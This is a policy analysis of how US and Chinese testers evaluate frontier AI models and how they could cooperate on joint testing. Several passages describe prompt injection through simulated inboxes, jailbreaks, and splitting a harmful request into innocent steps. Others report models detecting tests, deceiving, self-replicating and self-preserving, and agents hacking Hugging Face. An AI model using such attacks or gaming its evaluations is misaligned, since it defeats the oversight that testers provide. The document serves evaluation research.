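The security results were more favourable. CAISI tested the model as an office assistant, hiding malicious instructions in simulated emails, calendars and documents. None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked it, but it was more vulnerable than American models to attacks that an automated system had designed for each model.

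The safeguard results depended on how testers worded the request. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests but none of the ten longer tasks that asked it to build an attack without saying why. It also answered more of the sensitive biological questions than the American models did. A chatbot that has passed a Chinese content test may behave this way because it has learned to recognise forbidden wording better than it recognises dangerous tasks.

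#### DeepSeek V4 Pro

In the spring CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. As CAISI (2026) reported in May, the results varied greatly between tests:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 97% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 96% |
| Repairing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 81% |
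| Abstract puzzles, not public (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 79% |
| Rewriting programs, not public (PortBench) | 44% | 78% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32%, partly estimated | 71% |

CAISI combines such results using item response theory, a method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with an ability, θ, and each task as a question with a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), which depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results.

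It then converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 200 points roughly triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. DeepSeek's score was close to that of GPT-5, released about eight months earlier, so CAISI put the lag at eight months.

DeepSeek's own figures suggested a lag of about two months. CAISI confirmed one of DeepSeek's published scores, so there is no need to suspect that DeepSeek invented its numbers. DeepSeek mostly reported tests on which its model did well, whereas CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance and included private ones.

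#### Earlier models

CAISI published its first report, on DeepSeek's models, in autumn 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced that they trailed American models in performance, cost, security and adoption, and warned about censorship. CAISI was less harsh that November, when it found Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model up to then.

### Chinese tests that include American models

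The Shanghai AI Laboratory has published the broadest Chinese test of this kind. In July 2025 its researchers applied the yellow and red lines to 18 Chinese and American models in seven areas, including hacking, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems.

The researchers judged that none of the models had crossed a red line. No model reached even the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Most models reached the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, reached it for self-replication or deception. For biological and chemical risks, the researchers could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone.

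The researchers in this study applied the same lines to every model to find out which dangers were close, whereas CAISI asked which country was ahead. The study's hacking result predates Mythos and GLM-5.3, and several models would very likely cross the yellow line if the test were repeated today.

Chinese developers publish more recent comparisons when they launch models. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of reasoning about software flaws, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). A lead of 0.7 points means little unless both models had the same tools, time and number of tries. Z.ai also reported 54.4% on ExploitBench. CAISI had measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview on that test, but the two scores are not directly comparable. CAISI's own figures for GLM-5.2 differed between its two July reports,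 at 21.4% in one and 24% in the other.

Z.ai also worked with two universities and several Chinese security companies on what ChinaTechNews calls red-teaming. The model found 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects, including Android, Windows and macOS. The testers were using the model to attack other people's software, so the result is impressive evidence of its capability but isn't red-teaming of the model itself.

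Chinese testers can't download the strongest American models, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in mainland China. A Chinese laboratory that does get access normally gets the commercial version, with its filters on.

### How large is the gap?

The gap between the two countries' models can sound small or large depending on whether it is measured in test scores or in time. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. CAISI's estimates of four to eight months sound much larger. Both could be right, because almost every strong model scores above 90% on an easy test, and the last few points may take months of work.

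The reported lag also depends on how much weight each field gets. CAISI weights its five fields equally, including mathematics, where Chinese models are almost level with American ones. Giving mathematics half the total weight would make the lag smaller, and leaving it out would make the lag larger.

Testers outside the US government have reached similar figures for hacking. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier, whereas the gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. UK AISI works closely with CAISI, so its agreement is weaker support than Epoch AI's. Together, the results make it unlikely that CAISI has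 greatly exaggerated the American lead.

### Where national interest comes in

National interest probably affects what testers choose to measure more than how accurately they measure it. In its first DeepSeek report, CAISI counted low adoption among the Chinese models' failings, although the number of people using a model doesn't measure its safety. Tests for censorship are legitimate for a customer who wants accurate answers, but they favour American models almost by design, just as a Chinese regulator's list of forbidden political content favours Chinese ones.

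CAISI tested the American models with all the filters their customers get, and ran GLM-5.2 and other Chinese models without any added filters. This was reasonable, because a person who downloads the weights would use them that way. But Z.ai's own website may block more requests, and CAISI didn't test it. A fair summary is that downloaded Chinese models are easier to misuse than American models behind filters, which compares two ways of releasing models as well as two countries.

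CAISI faces political pressure in more than one direction. In November 2026 the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) published a joint report in which the chairmen compared Chinese models to the Huawei and ZTE equipment that Congress later paid to remove from American networks. The report attributes much of China's apparent progress to copying, but also cites "near-frontier performance" as a reason American firms adopt the models. A large gap between American and Chinese models would help an official who wants to show that chip controls work, while a small one would help an official who wants to alarm Congress. CAISI has also published a finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, which suits neither purpose.

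Some of the uncertainty about test results is common to both countries, because models can detect that they are being tested. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that in a few months Chinese models had gone from almost never detecting a test to detecting one nearly as often as American models. In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning included the observation that the scenario was probably fictional. Neither country gains an obvious advantage by keeping this problem to itself.

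Outside tests also don't cover what a company does in private. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest they could rule out serious deception. Current practice reaches only the first level, and the top two are not yet feasible. CAISI can repeat any test it likes on downloaded weights, but it can't see how DeepSeek trained the model, how the company uses it internally or which bad results the company chose not to publish.

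### How much developers disclose

Five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety results with at least one model release in the past year, according to a Concordia AI count that Thorbecke reports. The standard is low, since a company that published results for one model and none for its others would still count.

A proper comparison would apply the same standard to ten American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind usually publish a long document with test results when they launch an important model, though Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 weeks before publishing its document. The rate of publication is probably higher among the largest American developers than among their Chinese counterparts, but how much higher is unclear.

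A simple count also doesn't show what companies choose to reveal. CAISI noted that Z.ai published no results for GLM-5.2 on hacking, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. Two months later, Z.ai advertised GLM-5.3's hacking scores. Safety testers can use those scores, but they also help sell the model to security companies, while a table showing how often the model failed to refuse harmful requests would not. Counts in both countries would be more informative if they separated tests of what a model can do from tests of how well its safeguards work.

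### Does either government have the right institution?

Asia Society argues that neither government has a body that combines five functions: evaluating models, judging threats to national security, weighing the effects on industry, conducting diplomacy and getting political approval. It calls this the "expertise-authority gap". In its view, the 2024 Geneva channel did not survive the change of US president mainly because the generalists who staffed it had neither technical skill nor authority over frontier models.

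Events at CAISI in the first half of 2026 supported this argument, because they meant a foreign counterpart could not have relied on the centre for a long exchange. In April the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the government carried out the new executive order.

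CAISI's position has since improved. It was publishing again by 23 July, when the Kimi K3 results appeared. Under its new mandate it develops evaluation methods with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies, which links its technical skill more closely to their security authority. An agreement with the government's purchasing agency gives it a role in testing models that federal offices may buy. NIST has also published the centre's practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, and is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring uplift. Both documents are public, so American officials could share them with a Chinese delegation without revealing secrets.

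The power to make commitments still lies elsewhere. Bessent has the president's authority to lead the dialogue, but he has only a small staff, and the Treasury has little background in AI. CAISI's international role is partly to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" and to help ensure that the US dominates standards. That makes it a difficult partner for a Chinese institute that wants a common test.

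China's Cyberspace Administration can keep a chatbot off the market, which no American testing body can do, but its tests focus on content. The Shanghai AI Laboratory knows more about frontier risks but can't block a release. According to Asia Society, the foreign ministry lacks the rank to direct the agencies that manage AI, and the commerce ministry, despite its role in trade, can't get the security and military systems to comply. Z.ai itself announced its two-week delay. China has made no visible reforms to match the changes at CAISI.

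The two governments are also not moving together towards compulsory testing of frontier models. Shortly before the September talks, Kratsios met China's science minister, Yin Hejun, at a G20 meeting in North Carolina, where both countries signed principles that discourage new laws specific to AI. But the principles allow legislation on problems that existing law doesn't cover, and such legislation could include tests for dangerous capabilities.

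Asia Society's argument is stronger against a binding deal, such as a promise to delay a model that fails a test, than against an exchange of methods. For a binding deal, each delegation would need someone who could order a company to wait. If a senior official on each side had approved a meeting to exchange methods, CAISI's staff could explain how they check a model's settings, and the Shanghai researchers how they chose their yellow lines. Asia Society itself expects a mixture of technical and political channels to develop over one to two years, not a single all-powerful agency.

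Beijing's choice of participants would be an early sign of how seriously it takes the technical part of the talks. Asia Society is watching for Zeng Yi of Beijing-AISI, who also has experience at the United Nations. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence has relevant skills too, but Washington put it on a trade blacklist in 2025, which would make its presence awkward.

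## Joint testing by government institutes, and what a US-China exercise would need

The nearest precedent for a US-China test is a series of exercises in which government institutes from several countries ran the same tests on the same models and worked out why their results differed. The institutes belong to a network that began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members, not including China: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union,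 France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, count three published exercises:

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Singapore, Britain |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Unnamed models working as agents |
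| Tasks | School mathematics, reading, multilingual questions | Harmful requests, hacking | Fraud, leaks of private data, hacking |
| Languages | 14, in one of the tests | Ten, including Mandarin and Cantonese | Nine, including Mandarin |

### What happened when testers changed the settings

The first exercise was a trial run with harmless public tests. On the mathematics problems, Singapore's testers initially scored the model at 89.9%, well below the American figure. The teams exchanged code, read the model's replies together, and found that their software extracted the final answer in different ways and cut off the model's reasoning at different lengths. After they fixed this, Singapore got 96.2%, the Americans 96.4% and the British 94.8% (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). If two rival governments had published the original scores separately, each might have suspected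 the other of bias.

On the reading test, the teams deliberately worded their instructions differently. The British team scored the model at 73.3, the Singaporean team at 77.5 and the American team at 82.7. The American team had told the model to reason step by step and had spent longer improving its instructions. No team had made a mistake this time. The American score was closer to the model's best performance, while the other two were closer to what a user would get from a simple request.

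The second exercise tested safeguards in ten languages, using over 6,000 newly translated requests about crime, privacy, copyright and jailbreaks (attempts to trick the model). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two models gave acceptable replies 85.1% and 73.7% of the time on average. Safeguards were generally slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and weakest against jailbreaks. In Mandarin, some jailbreak techniques worked more than half the time.

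A third model graded the replies, and people then checked its marks. They disagreed with it on 10.6% of the Mandarin replies and 18.9% of the Japanese ones. In the most common type of disagreement, the automated grader accepted a reply that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help.

Human graders also disagreed with each other. When a model repeated a password by accident, the Chinese-language grader counted it as a leak and the English-language grader did not. Some Mandarin replies described a request as illegal and suggested a lawful alternative without explicitly refusing. The graders marked these replies as acceptable, but not as refusals. A low refusal rate therefore does not prove that safeguards are weak, particularly as the question sets also included some innocent requests.

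Translation could change the test. In Malay, a request to "forge" someone's handwriting became a request to "copy" it, which sounds much less suspicious. The Canadian testers working in Cantonese found that a question about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything, because the poem's copyright had expired in Canada. An American and a Chinese team would have the same problem with any request that is legal in only one of their countries.

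The second exercise also had a hacking part, for which the institutes agreed on the wording of prompts in advance. This saved time afterwards, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

### Testing agents

The third exercise was harder to run because it tested agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks about fraud and leaks. Testers translated the tasks and the code of the simulated tools into eight languages. If a task was openly malicious, the agent passed only by refusing outright. The two agents passed 46% and 23% of tasks on average. The chat models in the second exercise had done much better, although the tests were too different for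 an exact comparison.

The two automated graders were also less reliable here. Depending on the language, one disagreed with human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. They were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin both were stricter than the human graders. Applying a correction worked out in English would therefore have made the Mandarin scores worse.

In the hacking part, testers from Britain, Australia and the European Commission's AI Office (2025) changed one setting at a time. Seah and colleagues found that:

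- the choice of test affected success far more than any setting;
- making replies more random lowered one model's score but not the other's;
- rewording the agent's instructions had no significant effect;
- doubling the amount of text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text), hardly helped;
- running ten attempts gave little more certainty than running five.

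The way testers count repeated attempts still affects a model's score. On the easier hacking test, one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks in some attempts but not in others. Its score would be much higher if testers counted every task it solved at least once than if they averaged over all attempts.

The wording of instructions made a large difference in the first exercise and almost none in the third. A setting that didn't matter in one exercise may matter in the next, so testers have to record every setting.

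American testers did not take part in the third exercise, although the hacking part used software that CAISI wrote. CAISI remains active in the network, where it intends to "advocate for U.S. interests", according to NIST (2026).

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guide to best practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It recommends that testers who compare models always use the same scoring rules and graders, and check automated grading against human judgment. Whether they also need identical prompts depends on what they want to learn. The guide doesn't cover red-teaming or studies of human uplift, and it leaves most of the problems specific to agents to other documents, so American and Chinese testers could not simply adopt the network's rules on those subjects.

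### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

Competitors have tested each other's models at least once, without having to share model weights. In early summer 2025, OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*. ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* (2025) adds that the companies used public models through the access outside developers get, with some safety filters relaxed.

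Anthropic and OpenAI published their findings at the same time in August. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that neither company found a seriously misaligned model, but that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse and gave detailed instructions for making drugs. Each company therefore let a direct competitor publish unflattering results about its products.

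Anthropic and OpenAI ran different tests on each other's models, so the results don't show which company's models were safer. Anthropic looked at flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation and support for misuse, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, while OpenAI's tests included invented facts and hidden malicious instructions. The exchange was useful for finding weaknesses that a developer's own staff had missed, which doesn't require both sides to run the same test.

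The testing between OpenAI and Anthropic is only a partial precedent for the US and Chinese governments. Both companies are American, and each could have ended the other's access at any time. A Chinese laboratory's request for relaxed filters would raise questions of national security as well as competition.

### Why two teams can report different refusal rates

Test settings can greatly affect the results. In a hypothetical example, an American team and a Chinese team send the same 100 harmful requests to the same downloaded model, but use different settings. The American team reports 92 refusals, and the Chinese team reports 60.

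The Americans sent each request once, in English, and had people read the replies. The Chinese team sent each request five times, in Chinese, and counted it as refused only if all five replies were refusals. It also used an automated grader that detects only explicit refusals.

Suppose that in English the model always refuses 80 of the requests and refuses each of the other 20 about 60% of the time. With one try per request, it refuses about 92 (80 + 12). With five tries, the chance that it refuses one of the uncertain requests every time is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. It would therefore refuse only about two of those 20 every time, for a total of about 82.

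In Chinese, the model always refuses 70 requests and sometimes refuses another 30. When each request is tried five times, the model refuses about 72 of them every time. For 12 of those 72, at least one reply steered the user towards something lawful without explicitly saying no. A person would count that as a refusal, but the automated grader doesn't, so it counts only 60 requests as refused every time.

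| Language | Tries per request | Grader | Refused, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | People | 92 |
| English | 5 | People | 82 |
| Chinese | 5 | People | 72 |
| Chinese | 5 | Automated | 60 |

The teams can't fix this by subtracting a standard amount for language, because the gap between the languages changes with the number of tries. With one try, the model would refuse about 88 requests in Chinese, four fewer than in English. That difference could easily be chance, but with five tries the gap grows to ten requests.

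Matching scores can also mislead the teams. Suppose the Chinese team's grader has the opposite fault, which was common in the network's second exercise, and mistakes a warning followed by help for a refusal. If it does this for 20 of the 28 requests that the model sometimes answers in Chinese, the team will report a score of 92. The two teams' scores will then match, but both teams will have missed most of the problem.

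Before they compare refusal rates, they need to agree on:

- the exact version of the model, and any filters or standing instructions added to it;
- the translation of every request, which native speakers on both teams should check;
- the number of tries, and whether a single harmful reply counts as a failure;
- how random the replies may be and how long;
- what counts as a refusal, and how to mark gibberish or a reply in the wrong language;
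- the grader, and a sample of replies that people on both teams mark separately to check it.

If the institutes have already run the test, they can still exchange the model's replies and grade each other's. Any difference in scores that then disappears came from the grading, and the rest came from how they questioned the model.

### The World Internet Conference's proposal

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report published in China in November 2026, recommends starting with this kind of work. The three led the project for the World Internet Conference, which is based in Beijing. Zeng heads Beijing-AISI, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh works at the University of Cambridge. The contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and CAICT, but nobody from CAISI or a leading American model developer.

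The report proposes that countries first exchange methods and evaluate models jointly, then "gradually explore" mutual recognition, under which one country would accept another's test results. It also recommends joint red-teaming under controlled conditions, without giving it a fixed place in this order. Joint red-teaming would fit naturally between the two stages, since it requires more trust than comparing methods and less than relying on a foreign result. The report sets no dates and doesn't say how accurate a country's tests must be before others accept them.

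Qiao and colleagues also assessed how well 24 countries, including the United States and China, had prepared for frontier AI risks. Around a quarter had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but didn't. Fewer than 30% had such arrangements for warning other countries, sharing cases and holding joint exercises. More than half were well set up to take part in international bodies and share evaluation protocols.

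The assessment relied on public information up to 31 August 2026, so it would miss confidential arrangements between governments. It also checked only whether arrangements existed and did not count the reports sent through them. Still, it suggests that the planned US-China incident channel would be unusual, and that the two governments would have no well-tested system elsewhere to copy.

### A first exercise with public models

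An American and a Chinese team could start with one open-weight model from each country, so neither side would have to give the other access. The tasks could be harmless. For instance, testers could tell a model to keep an invented password secret and then try to extract it, or they could hide an instruction in an agent's simulated inbox telling it to forward a cake recipe to a stranger. Such tasks test the same methods as dangerous ones, including translation, repeated tries and grading.

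Each team could write 50 tasks in its own language and translate the other's 50. They would write down all settings and their definition of a failure before starting, as the institutes suggested after the first exercise. Each team would then run both models on its own computers, exchange the full replies, and look for the causes of any differences. They would publish the scores before and after any corrections, as Singapore did.

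A US-China exercise need not take long. The American, British and Singaporean teams tested in October and November 2024 and met weekly. Suitable software already exists, including Singapore's open-source Moonshot. A Chinese institute could begin alone by repeating the Mandarin part of the second exercise, because the requests are public and both models are open-weight.

Both teams should run the models themselves. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes that led the network's exercises also ran the models, while some other members mainly supplied translations, tasks or grading. If CAISI ran every test and a Chinese laboratory only translated the questions, or the reverse, the side that only translated would have little reason to trust the scores.

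### What would still block it

The first obstacle is that even this modest exercise would need approval from senior officials in both countries. The United States stayed out of the network's last exercise, even though the participants were its partners.

The teams would also learn little from the results about the dangers that worry both governments most, because a model that keeps an invented password secret may still help someone attack a hospital. Testing for those dangers would require realistic tasks. According to the UK AI Security Institute, Canada's institute recommends that testers be open about their purpose and methods but withhold sensitive questions on hacking and CBRN weapons, as well as the details of successful jailbreaks.

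Closed models are harder still. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, testers see only the model's replies. With grey-box access, they also see some of what happens inside the model, and with white-box access they can examine all of it and retrain the model. Deeper access makes testers less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but it could also help them copy the model's design or misuse a version without safeguards.

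Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with controlled interfaces, temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements. That is plausible for an independent auditor, which a company can sue, but much less plausible for an institute with ties to a rival government. Even UK AISI had access to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week before its release.

Closed models also make mutual recognition difficult. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether anyone softened or withheld bad results. An official who doubts a foreign result can have the test repeated at home only if the model is open-weight.

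## What can be shared without helping a rival

When American and Chinese testers compare methods, some of what they learn could also help them build stronger models or weapons. Such exchanges carry four dangers, according to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues' *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025):

- the work could advance AI capabilities everywhere, including dangerous ones;
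- it could advance the rival's capabilities in particular, and so shrink the leader's lead;
- it could expose secrets about other sensitive technology, such as weak points in a country's power grid;
- it could give the rival an opening for harm, for instance a chance to hide a back door in shared software.

Sharing a technique can carry two different risks, and a government might accept one but refuse the other. If the technique improves every country's models equally, the leader stays ahead but the world has more dangerous models. If it mainly helps the country that is behind, the leader loses ground even though no new capability has been created.

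Safety work can advance capabilities because the same technique often improves both. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce answers that get better ratings. Developers use this method to teach models to refuse harmful requests, but it also makes them more useful for other requests.

### Four kinds of cooperation

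Bucknall and colleagues then assessed four areas in which experts had proposed cooperation or governments had already begun it.

| Area | Example | Main dangers | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors see other secrets; a hidden back door lets a cheat pass | Lower |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A country steers the standard to suit its own companies | Lower |
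| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster | Partners use it to build stronger models, or tamper with it | Higher |
| Evaluations | Measuring how well a model can hack | The methods improve the model, or the content is secret | Higher |

They don't advise rivals to avoid infrastructure and evaluations, only to expect more difficulty there.

Bucknall and colleagues rate verification as relatively safe for rivals to cooperate on because a verifier only checks a claim that someone has already made. If a developer claims to have trained a model on a certain dataset, the verifier only has to confirm or refute that. An evaluator, by contrast, may discover something that even the developer didn't know. Verification still has risks. Inspectors who visit a data centre to count its chips will also see its security systems, and partners who design a checking tool together could each try to plant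 a flaw that lets them cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

They judged joint research on verification favourably, and such research is much easier to accept than inspections by a rival. But many of the methods are far from ready. Mathematical proofs that software meets its specification, for example, don't yet work for language models in open-ended use. Joint research is therefore fairly safe, but it won't soon help an official who doubts a foreign test result.

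The assessment covers only risks, so it can't show which area would do the most good. Its contributors also have an interest in finding something that rivals can safely discuss. They include Bengio, who co-founded IDAIS, and Singer, who convenes track 2 dialogues.

### Why evaluations are harder to share than protocols

A protocol records what all the parties already know, so they can write one without revealing anything. The main risk is political, because governments and companies often try to bend international standards in their own favour. Even so, Bucknall and colleagues think the most influential standards bodies work well.

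Sharing an evaluation can give the other side knowledge it lacks. Testers try to bring out a model's best performance, and a technique that does this for them will work for any user. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks and could have been passed on in a five-minute conversation. Some developers later included this prompt in the standing instructions of their reasoning models.

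A good test for a dangerous ability is also useful to anyone who wants that ability. A developer trying to build a model that hacks well can use a hacking test to check whether each new version is better than the last. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out that the developer could also use the test for training.

Testing can also require secret information. To assess whether a model could attack a country's power grid, for example, testers need to know how the grid's defences work. Joint testing may require each side to give the other special access to its models and testing systems, which a dishonest partner could damage or copy.

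But many evaluations involve none of this. Rivals could compare tests for false or biased answers without touching on national security. They could also share general testing software, such as Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, or work together on common testing problems, such as test questions leaking into a model's training data. The poor rating for evaluations comes mostly from tests of dangerous abilities.

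RAND is more cautious about technical exchange in general. Safety research into how models work internally has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which would particularly help Chinese developers who are short of chips. RAND also worries that if AI becomes somewhat safer, a military may trust it enough to put it into weapons for which it is still too unreliable. RAND calls this concern "seatbelts and brakes". It therefore suggests that Americans stick to risk-management frameworks, red lines, incident reporting and how to run a safety institute.

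RAND accepts that China's researchers will discover most of these techniques anyway, but argues that even a few months' lead could be important. CAISI estimates the American lead at four to eight months, so a technique that saved Chinese developers two months would shrink that lead by a quarter to a half. Few safety techniques are likely to save that much time, but testers may not know in advance which ones will.

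### Three things a tester might bring to a meeting

The four dangers are easier to judge for a particular item than for a whole field. Suppose an American tester is preparing to meet a Chinese counterpart and could bring a description of how her red team works, a set of 200 hacking tests with answers, or a one-sentence description of an attack that got past a model's safeguards. A Chinese tester would face the same choice. Reasonable ratings might be:

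| Item | Advances capabilities everywhere | Advances the rival's | Exposes secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red team's staffing and procedure | Very low | Low | Low to moderate | Low |
| Hacking tests with answers | Moderate | High | High | High |
| Working attack, in general terms | Low | Low | Moderate | High until fixed |

**Staffing and procedure.** The tester could explain how many people are on the team, what skills they have, how long they work on a model, how they record a success and who can delay a release. None of this would help a rival make a model more capable, but it could reveal something about the developer. If the team had recently hired six virologists, a listener might conclude that the company's newest model was unusually good at biology. The tester can avoid this by describing a typical team, or one that tested a model already on sale.

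A Chinese developer that received the test set could train a model on its 200 tasks or use them to measure progress. The choice of tasks would also reveal what American officials fear, especially if some imitated real American systems. The Chinese side could also teach a model to refuse only those 200 requests, so that it passed the test but remained just as dangerous. Harmless tests, such as tricking a model into revealing an invented password, are much safer to share, although they too become useless once developers train on them.

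Leaving out the details of an attack may not help much, because some attacks are simple enough to describe in a sentence. A skilled reader could rebuild one in an afternoon from a general description such as "We split the request into innocent-looking steps." That description would help Chinese developers protect their own models, but it would also help anyone who wanted to attack American ones. The tester should therefore wait until American developers have fixed the weakness before sharing it. An open-weight model can never be fully fixed, because nobody can repair the copies that people have already downloaded.

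So the tester could share the procedure now, the attack later, and the hacking tests probably never.

### A list of safer topics

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, drew up a list of topics for track 2 meetings in May 2024. Its authors, Guest and Williams, had two worries. A meeting might spread knowledge of how to build more dangerous AI, or it might reveal how capable a country's AI already is. They thought participants could discuss the following at fairly low risk:

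- *developers' practices*, including lessons from putting them into effect and company policies that link safeguards to a model's abilities;
- *national rules*, including what each country has learned from regulating AI and which risks a country can handle alone;
- *international arrangements*, including red lines and possible new institutions;
- *keeping dangerous AI from third parties*, for example through norms on what researchers should publish;
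- *how a catastrophe could happen*, based on published research;
- *safety techniques that add little capability*, such as detecting unusual behaviour, stopping a model from seeking power, and keeping several AI systems safe when they interact;
- *safety evaluations*, including auditors' access to models and tests for whether a model can evade human control.

Most of these are safe only if participants keep to public information. Even then, the choice of subject can reveal something. If the American participants kept raising AI-designed pathogens, their Chinese counterparts might infer, rightly or wrongly, that an unreleased American model had become good at designing them. A sudden increase in a developer's safety measures could give the same impression.

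Guest and Williams would share technical details of tests for evasion but not of tests for offensive abilities. They reason that a rival could use a model's hacking skill against the United States but would gain little from a model that escapes its own developers. They admit that the line is imperfect. METR, which evaluates AI models, has studied whether models can copy themselves, and that work might also help people build better AI agents for any purpose.

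Deciding what is safe to share has become harder since 2024. An agent that breaks out of its developer's computers needs many of the same skills as one that breaks into somebody else's. OpenAI's agents used such skills when they hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. How to detect whether a model lies to its testers is still fairly safe to discuss, but a test of whether it can escape from a secure network now looks much like a hacking test.

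### What Chinese and American policy documents have in common

Two countries may be able to discuss a subject safely but not want to. To find where their concerns overlap, Siddiqui and colleagues compared 30 Chinese and 14 American policy documents, including government rules, technical standards and companies' reports on their models. They read each document line by line in its original language, collected 430 passages, and sorted them with a modified version of AGORA, Georgetown University's classification of AI risks and policies. Two of the researchers then independently judged how far the countries agreed on each topic and settled their differences by discussion.

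| Overlap | Risks | Ways to govern AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users know too little about a system; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing together companies, experts and officials |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity, bias, lack of robustness, systems nobody can explain | Evaluations, adversarial testing, outside audits, licensing or registration, watermarks |
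| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments, disclosure, liability, trial schemes, controls on inputs such as chips |

Evaluations and adversarial testing fall in the middle because the two countries agree that developers should test but not on what they should test for. The American documents stressed hacking and weapons. CAICT's safety test covered hazardous chemicals, but grouped them with gambling and pornography as forbidden content. Testers using that approach check whether a model mentions something forbidden, not how much it would help someone cause harm. American documents also treated independent audits as desirable in themselves, while Chinese ones treated them as an option for companies that couldn't do the work themselves.

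A Chinese standard from 2023 could be a good starting point for an exchange. It calls for providers to test machine-learning systems against several kinds of attacker, from one who sees only the system's inputs and outputs to one with full control of its inner workings. American testers distinguish levels of access in a similar way, so the two sides could compare published procedures without revealing anything new.

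The results depend heavily on the researchers' judgment. They did not measure how often two people would sort the same passage the same way, which is a standard check in this kind of research. The sample included 13 Chinese company documents but only three American ones. A word that appears in both countries' documents may also mean different things to their officials, as the Brookings and Tsinghua glossaries show.

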